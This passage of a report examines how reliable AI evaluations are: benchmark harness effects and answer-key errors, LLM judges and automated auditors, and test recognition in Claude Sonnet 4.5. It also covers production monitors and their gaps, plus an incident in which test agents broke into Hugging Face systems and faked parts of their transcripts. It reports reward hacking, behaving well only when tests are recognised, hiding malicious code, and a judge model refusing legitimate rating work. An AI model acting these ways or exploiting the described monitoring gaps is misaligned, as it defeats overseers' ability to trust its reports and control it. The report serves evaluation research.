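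| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. Reasoning effort appears to matter enormously to success at these games in the left-hand column, but hardly at all in the right-hand column.

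OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory makes such a difference. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the harness can have a very large effect.

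Readers are easily misled when they compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement but smaller than the one reported.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they are useful for different purposes. The shared harness is better for comparing models from different companies. An overseer needs the product's own harness to predict what the product will do. They need whichever harness the model performs best in to find out whether it could do something dangerous, since an attacker would look for that harness too.

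### Errors in the tests themselves

Even with a suitable harness, a benchmark's answer key may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests it can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before release.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

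- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something that the problem didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.
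- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audited problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. A model that solved every sound problem but failed those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% could have come from the tests rather than the models.

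Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its problems or answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's chain of thought included information about when the real project had introduced it. Passing that test showed that the model remembered the project's history, which wouldn't help a customer with a new bug.

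OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 249.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests barely check the requested feature. In 9.4% of all tasks, this was the most common fault the engineers named. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so an overseer can't correct for them by adding a few points.

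Mathematics benchmarks have clearer answers but still contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and vetted by experts for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts by the news aggregator Backlist. So the old scores ranked models fairly well but were a poor measure of how many such problems each could solve.

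### Whether a safety score measures safety

A test with no errors can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of its classic requirements to AI. Tests of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

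Safety benchmarks can easily fail the second requirement. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. A model may answer wrongly because it repeats what people commonly say, or because it doesn't know the facts. A more knowledgeable model will tend to score higher even if it is no more inclined to tell the truth.

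In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of dozens of models on capability benchmarks into a single score for general capability, then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Some safety benchmarks did not correlate closely with capability, and on tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models received worse safety scores.

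A simplified version of the latent factor model, a standard tool for studying test scores, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model's score $x$ depends on its capability $c$ and its honesty $s$:

$$x = 3c + s$$

A model with $c = 10$ and $s = 10$ scores 40. Its successor, with $c = 20$ and $s = 0$, scores 60. The benchmark is named as a measure of honesty, but the score rose by half while honesty fell to zero. Real scores also contain noise, and researchers have to estimate the coefficients from many models and benchmarks.

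A safety benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, since users benefit when a model stops giving false medical advice, whatever the reason. But its score gives an overseer little information beyond the capability scores, and it can't support the claim that a new training method made the model more honest. In 2025, Ren and other researchers released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They first asked each model neutrally about a fact, then pressured it to say something else and checked whether it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest.

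Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that the test was valid. While 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that companies now use for many safety decisions.

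A benchmark can be a valid test of a narrow skill without being a valid test of a broader one. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, is a generally valid test of school maths. Its scores are weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did noticeably worse on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

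### AI judges and automated auditors

A program can easily mark multiple-choice and maths answers, but it can't check by simple matching whether an agent flattered its user. Evaluators increasingly use a language model to judge such behaviour, so the scores depend partly on which model is the judge. In Young's study of planted cues, changing the judge moved one model from seventh place to first.

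A judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate of a behaviour is $p$, the judge catches a share TPR of real cases and wrongly flags a share FPR of innocent ones, then the rate that appears on the dashboard is

$$q = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones. If 2% of transcripts are bad, the dashboard shows 6.7%. If a safety fix then halves the true rate to 1%, the dashboard shows 5.85%, so the fix looks far less effective than it was. An evaluator can calculate the true rate from the flagged rate, but only with good estimates of the judge's error rates on transcripts like these, which requires people to label a sample.

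Automated auditing gives language models even more of the work. In Petri, which AuditBench also used, an auditor model tries to get the target model to misbehave by inventing a scenario, playing the user and simulating the computer system. A judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rating depends on background material that only the auditor receives.

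Some auditors received a real codebase to draw on for inspiration. Others received the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target model taking it. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and there were about 20 audits for each combination. The table gives the average ratings from three language-model judges for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task.

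| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The rating for Grok 4.5 ranges from 1.3 to 9.1, although the audited model is the same throughout. A dashboard showing 1.3 would give a very different impression of how often Grok cheats than one showing 9.1.

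Transcripts seemed to help auditors elicit the behaviour from their targets, but in a follow-up experiment the benchmark's abstract had most of the same effect without transcripts. The auditors had probably learned what kind of scenario to build and little about the particular target. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on ratings for flattery or for following harmful instructions.

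The codebase lowered the ratings whenever they were high enough to fall. It may have kept the auditor to an ordinary scenario and made it less inventive, in which case the low ratings could miss cheating that would happen in use. Or it may have made the scenario more realistic, and models may cheat less on tasks that look real. In that case, audits without a codebase overstate how often the model cheats on real work. Slater and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was correct, and an overseer would need to know that to estimate real behaviour.

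The judges agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers collected no human ratings to compare with the judges' ratings. They had first chosen Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge but replaced it because it often refused to rate the transcripts. They also lost data in the tests of harmful instructions, because a safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase.

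Automated auditors are still useful. A transcript in which a model plainly cheats proves that the model can cheat, however the auditor brought it about, and a more inventive auditor will find more such transcripts. But the average rating does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### The case for aggregate scores

It would usually be a mistake for an overseer to ignore scores because of these problems and read transcripts or study the model's internals instead.

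Scores allow comparisons because two models can take the same test under the same conditions, whereas a feature in one model's dictionary may have no counterpart in the other's. The comparison can also hold when the test has serious errors, as it seems to have done for FrontierMath, because a faulty answer key affects every model that takes the test.

Evaluation scores also show trends. METR argues that the rate of progress matters more than any one model's time horizon. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so the trend changes little whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, is 0.5 seconds or 3. Random errors in the estimated task lengths also had little effect on the trend. METR stands by its finding that the horizon doubled every six to seven months over the long run, though it says it does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

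This defence works for errors that are random or roughly constant over time. Cheating and contamination may be neither, since newer models can be better at exploiting a test and there have been more chances for it to enter their training data. The human times for most of METR's longest tasks are also estimated rather than measured, and consistent errors in those estimates could distort the apparent speed of recent progress. A long trend in software tasks also doesn't carry over to other work. METR reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

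The best argument for scores is that other people can show when they are wrong. Anyone who reads the description of the `get_annotation` problem and runs the tests can see its flaw. METR was able to refit its curve and report that an earlier mistake had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. Claims about internals are often harder to correct, because nobody has an answer key for what a model "suspects" or "intends". But if a company reports a safety score without publishing the test items, the judge's instructions or any transcripts, outsiders have little more to check than with a story about the model's internals.

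### From a score to a claim about behaviour in use

A company would need about 3,000 independent test runs without a violation to support a claim that its coding agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000. If one run had a violation, it would need about 4,700 runs in total.

The test tasks should be a random sample of what customers ask for, including unusual requests. The agent should have the same harness, tools and permissions as in the product. The company also has to define a violation before it sees the results. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that reading a forbidden file doesn't count because the agent changed nothing.

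The limit also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of all violations, 3,000 runs with no flags support only an upper limit of two violations per 1,000 runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, it will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to read those transcripts before the company can report any figure. People should also read a sample of the transcripts that the judge passed, since that is the only way to estimate how many violations it misses.

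These runs would support the claim only for the average task. If customers use the agent for ten kinds of work and the company wants to make the same promise about each, it needs 3,000 clean runs of each kind, or 30,000 in total. The promise also covers only the version tested, so the company needs new runs whenever it changes the model or the harness. It also depends on the agent behaving the same way when it recognises a test as it does in ordinary use, which no number of ordinary test runs can establish.

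Few companies could do this for every behaviour that matters, but they can limit their claims to what the evidence supports. After 300 runs on realistic tasks without a violation, a company can say that the violation rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. If customers run the agent a million times a month, there could still be nearly 10,000 violations a month, and the overseer can decide whether that is acceptable.

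## How developers, institutes and regulators rely on these tools

A model that passes every safety test may be well behaved in general, or it may behave well only because it recognises the tests. Running more tests of the same sort can't establish which explanation is right. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations that it doesn't recognise as tests. It will misbehave in only 1% of all its tests. If 5% of its real tasks look like tests to it, it will misbehave in 9.5% of its real tasks.

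Anthropic used interpretability tools to study this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and published enough detail for outsiders to judge the attempt.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release, describes 100 "honeypot" prompts. Each gives the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting audit files that link its recommendations to payments it receives. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of them, but in over 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Fewer than 20 responses had no such remark, and zero failures in 20 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

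Anthropic had already found four SAE features that became more active on tests of misalignment as training went on. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Its researchers also exaggerated the difference between the new model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4:

$$\ell_\alpha = \ell_{4.5} + \alpha\,(\ell_{4.5} - \ell_{4})$$

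Here $\ell_{4.5}$ and $\ell_4$ are the raw scores that the two models give to each possible next token. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles its difference from Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model's reply to one honeypot began with a statement that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating financial records. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the information is present in the ordinary model even when its replies are unlikely to mention it. However, the method magnifies every difference between the models, and on other tests it mostly made the replies blunter.

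To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress it. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting the activation $h$ at the end of one sentence from the activation at the end of the other gives a direction $v$, which the researchers then subtracted from the model's activations at every token:

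$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - c\,v$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the push. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often on the honeypots, but affected its behaviour less consistently.

| Test | Responses mentioning a test (normal model) | Misaligned actions (normal model) | Misaligned actions (most effective inhibition) |
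|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot result is the most persuasive. A rise from no failures in 100 to eight or nine would rarely happen by chance, although the researchers had 14 directions to choose from and tuned the strength by hand to get large effects without garbling the text. They also inhibited ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions, so inhibition at that strength isn't enough by itself to make the model misbehave. That control is a weaker check on the four directions from sentence pairs, because Anthropic didn't scale those to the same size. On research sabotage, the increase was only one or a few responses in 50, too small to distinguish from chance.

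Anthropic finds a comparison with Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots, partly reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than that, even with its recognition of tests inhibited. With 100 prompts, a difference between 9% and 11% means very little. The sabotage test is better evidence, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved there more than 40% of the time. Inhibiting recognition had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. This suggests that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

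In one honeypot, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When researchers inhibited a direction for "testing", the model deleted them. Anthropic calls this suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal. It adds that the intervention may instead have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

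If these features matter in the normal model, they should also help predict which responses are misaligned. The researchers checked this on 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished misaligned from aligned ones only slightly better than chance, and Anthropic stresses how weak this result is. So overseers could use the features to change the behaviour somewhat, but could hardly use them to predict it.

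### Recognition has no answer key

In an auditing game, experimenters can check answers against the truth, but nobody can do the same for a claim about whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised a particular test that it didn't mention.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) shows that simple probes can tell test prompts from real ones by reading a model's activations, and that they correctly classify current safety tests as tests. But the prompts were labelled by where they came from, so this accuracy doesn't establish that the model recognised them as tests. Test prompts may differ from real ones in wording or format, and a probe could pick up those differences even if the model makes no use of them, just as probes found sentiment in an untrained BERT.

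Steering gives better evidence, because it changes behaviour, but one direction may combine two concepts. If a "testing" direction also contained some "behave ethically", inhibiting it would cause misbehaviour even if recognising the test had no effect. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it is less likely, because neither the sentence pairs nor the passages that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct. However, the passages that activate a feature are a limited guide to what happens when someone changes it.

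Outside readers disagreed about how much the tests proved. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepted that the model's ability to recognise tests could explain much of its improvement, but doubted that this was the main cause. The model had also improved on tests that look exactly like situations it could meet in use, which it can't know are tests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review replied that this is not strong evidence, because a scheming model's best strategy is usually to misbehave very rarely. The reply is sound, but it applies to any record of good behaviour, however long. It explains why people want evidence from the model's internals.

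Comparing test results with behaviour in real use is the closest available substitute for checking them against known correct answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself and what it is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising because one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. For instance, a model that reads a warning as part of a puzzle might try to get round it.

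An overseer therefore can't correct a score by assuming that recognising a test always makes a model look safer. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so the tests still helped to compare models. But checking test scores against production only works for behaviour common enough to observe there, so it can't show how a model would act in a rare, very high-stakes situation.

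### How much weight release decisions give to internals

A LessWrong commenter counted 65 pages on alignment in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, 26 of them on the model's internals. Anthropic concluded from "the preponderance of the evidence" that the model was very likely one of the most trustworthy yet released, but called the science of assessing alignment "extremely nascent". It also wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to be confident about how it behaves in real use.

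The internal evidence therefore supported a judgement that also rested on many behavioural tests. It would have been hard to decide the matter on the internal evidence alone, because Anthropic had not set a threshold in advance for how much misbehaviour under inhibition would be too much. An overseer could set that threshold before running the experiment, along with the directions and the steering strength. There would still be no ground truth to check the result against, but the developer could not decide afterwards that 9% is reassuring.

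A month later, Anthropic responded to the problem differently. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the company declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised them even when it didn't say so. Withholding a score that looks good but means little is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with no figure for those scenarios.

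Later cards also cover model internals. One from Anthropic has sections on inhibiting representations of test recognition and on monitoring features for deception by omission. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". The company says this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far and that it will keep watching the trend. A probe with labelled prompts can support the claim about representations, but the claim about behaviour depends on how the model would have acted if it hadn't recognised the test. Researchers can only estimate that by steering the model or making the test more realistic.

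OpenAI's post on measuring alignment describes three main sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of them requires reading activations. OpenAI says that it combines these sources with controlled experiments when making decisions about training and release, and that flags for misalignment during training can lead it to modify or pause a run.

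Outside evaluators usually can't repeat an experiment like Anthropic's because they don't have the model's weights. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that a deceptive model could recognise when it is being tested and appear harmless, and that external evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to internals. That access would let them check the developer's choice of directions and controls, but they would still have no known correct answers to compare the results with.

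### Monitoring models at work

A monitor has an easier job than an auditor, because it only needs to notice that something is going wrong. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published on 2 December 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers more than whether a chain of thought is readable. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

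The institute has also tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its own tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. The decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. A monitor that worked on earlier models may not work as well on the next one, so a developer needs to test it again on each new model.

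NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an OpenAI system whose first screen is a set of probes on the model's activations, tuned to catch as much as possible even if that means more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they pass. Any single missed case has only a 5% chance of being reviewed, but if the probes miss 60 cases, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer receives at least one of them, assuming the sample is random. This is a modest use of model internals, and it is defensible because nobody has to know why a probe fires as long as somebody measures how often it is wrong.

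People further downstream have much less information. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. At OpenAI, an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and its review arrives about 30 minutes after the session. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week. A warning may arrive after someone has merged the code, and when a new model comes into use, the monitor may still apply rules written for the old one.

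The same analysis warns that reviewers receive the agent's own account of its work along with the code, and tend to accept its stated intentions. The researchers worked from companies' public documents and didn't observe any reviewers, so they haven't measured this risk. The overreliance in the fact-checking experiment with Gemini makes the risk plausible. A developer could run a similar trial by hiding the agent's account until the reviewer has formed a first opinion.

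### Explaining an incident from records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated why and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scorer operated, rather than to steal the answers.

The evidence for this came almost entirely from what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation, drawing on METR's published report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. METR found that they had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the faking it found was small in scale, but METR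 couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

METR also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This is probably the more serious limit, because an investigator who can rerun a model can remove the scorer from the task, or describe it differently, and see whether the behaviour stops. METR could only infer motives from the record, which supports "seemed mainly motivated by" but not much more. The inference is still reasonable, because the agents wrote much of this text while planning and coordinating, and a plan that other agents have to follow can't be entirely fictional.

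Henry notes that "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91 pages, and argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read its internals. He also quotes a caution from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents with long chains of thought. Recorded activations would have been useful evidence because the agents couldn't easily have edited them. But it's doubtful that anyone could have read a motive in them, since none of the tools tested on CHIVE helped to predict causes in much simpler conversations.

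OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first signs more than a day before the breach. Its strengthened system flagged suspicious behaviour in a simulation of the incident, but OpenAI built that system after it knew what to look for, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect the next incident.

### Insurers and banks

Outside the laboratories, an explanation often has to satisfy a board or a regulator. Fei Huang, who studies insurance risk, and Giles Hooker, a statistician at the Wharton School, report that they and a colleague modified an insurance pricing model so that its partial dependence plots looked neutral on characteristics such as the driver's age. The model's predictions for real customers hardly changed. They use the term "interpretability arbitrage" for satisfying the people who check the plot while leaving the decisions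 as they were.

This is possible because a partial dependence plot averages over invented records, including combinations of values that almost no real customer has. The hospital's flat line was misleading by accident. This research shows that someone could also produce a misleading plot deliberately, though it doesn't show that any insurer has.

Huang and Hooker advise boards to look at what the model charges real groups of customers, to treat plots as signals rather than proof, and to employ people who can challenge them. The first recommendation is the most useful, but unlike the plot, it does not address how the model uses a single feature such as age. If young drivers pay more on average, the model may be using their age or their short driving histories. To find out which, an auditor would have to compare real customers who differ in age but have similar histories, and there may be few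 of them.

Banks are also interested in mechanistic methods. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. To judge such a monitor, a bank's risk committee would need to know how many real problems it catches in the bank's own transcripts, and how many of those a monitor that reads only the text would also catch.

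A bank needs access to a model's activations to build a monitor of this kind. *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, points out that users of closed models have to trust the provider for this, whereas they can examine models with downloadable weights directly. The post also describes an AISI test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. Standard security monitoring caught it, so a firm without access to internals can still detect some misbehaviour.

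Cost is another obstacle. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing every reasoning step and action would be impractical, and the records are spread across companies that don't share them. Automatic checks added more than 20% to the cost of running the model in one case at Anthropic, and people still have to review the alerts. A firm under these pressures is likely to keep summaries and discard the detail needed to check them.

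### What the EU AI Act expects overseers to know

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm.

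Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system. The provider must enable them to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

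These duties, particularly the one about limitations, come close to requiring real understanding as this report defines it. But the Act sets no test of whether an overseer understands the system. A provider can supply full instructions and a clear dashboard to someone who then predicts the system's behaviour no better than before. Having the overseer predict the system's output on new cases would reveal this, though the experiments on readers suggest that asking them whether they understand it would not.

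The duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. General-purpose models such as Claude come under a separate part of the Act, so Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern the systems that companies build with them.

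Regulators may not have the methods they need by then. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the American standards agency, which found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use. The correct answers needed to check outputs are often unavailable, and there is no standard way to detect drift in a system's performance. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, so they will have to choose unvalidated measures.

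Britain has taken a voluntary approach to frontier models. UK AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee these systems. It does not seek to impose requirements, and hopes to work with the companies on practices that could later become technical standards. This at least leaves time to test methods before rules depend on them.

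### Four views on relying on interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability as a safeguard in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the ideal tool to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. His central argument is that examining a model's internals could provide an independent test of the model, provided the examination plays no part in training. Training rewards a model for looking well behaved, so its good behaviour is partly a product of the process that overseers want to check.

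The argument is a reason to want a reliable tool, but not evidence that one is within reach. For that evidence, Amodei points to progress in the field, including the auditing game in which teams found a planted objective. Results since then are mixed at best, since white-box tools often did worse than good prompting in AuditBench. Amodei also doesn't propose to rely on interpretability alone. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out a five-part plan for legislation.

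Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods leave so much of a model unexplained that an investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. A capable model might also represent its intentions in a form the tools don't detect. One reply is that engineers with a nearly complete explanation of a model could run only the part they understand and discard the rest. No existing explanation of a large model is nearly that complete, and difficult tasks might require the discarded part.

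Nanda still sees a use for interpretability, because black-box methods aren't reliable either, and he recommends combining several imperfect layers. If a text monitor misses 20% of serious cases and a probe misses half of those, the two together miss 10%. If the probe catches only cases that the text monitor has already caught, it adds nothing. The value of a layer therefore depends on whether its errors differ from those of the other layers. Developers can measure this on planted cases but seldom report it.

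Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that people can't expect to reduce its behaviour to a short account of its parts. They add that years of work on saliency maps, circuits and sparse autoencoders have produced little of practical use. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with a property such as honesty and finding the overall pattern of activations that goes with it.

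Some of the evidence supports top-down methods. In the MIB benchmark, a method that learned directions from labelled examples located a known concept better than the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did. But top-down methods need someone to name the concept in advance. Anthropic used both approaches on Sonnet 4.5. In its longer automated audits, two directions stood out because inhibiting either one increased several kinds of bad behaviour: the SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content" and the direction derived from the "fictional" and "real" sentences. Researchers found the SAE feature without naming the concept first. Neither approach made it possible to predict the model's behaviour well.

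Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In a 2019 paper, she argued that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead. She also disputes that simpler models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

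Her argument is strong for insurance and credit, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful facts. An insurer with a short table of rules doesn't need a partial dependence plot, because an auditor can see from the table what happens when the driver's age changes. The auditor would still have to check whether a permitted input, such as postcode, stands in for a forbidden one. However, her evidence comes mainly from data of this kind and doesn't show that anyone could write a chatbot or a coding agent as a readable set of rules. For those systems, her position raises the question of whether a decision needs a general-purpose model, or whether the model could help engineers build a simpler system that people can check before it decides anything.
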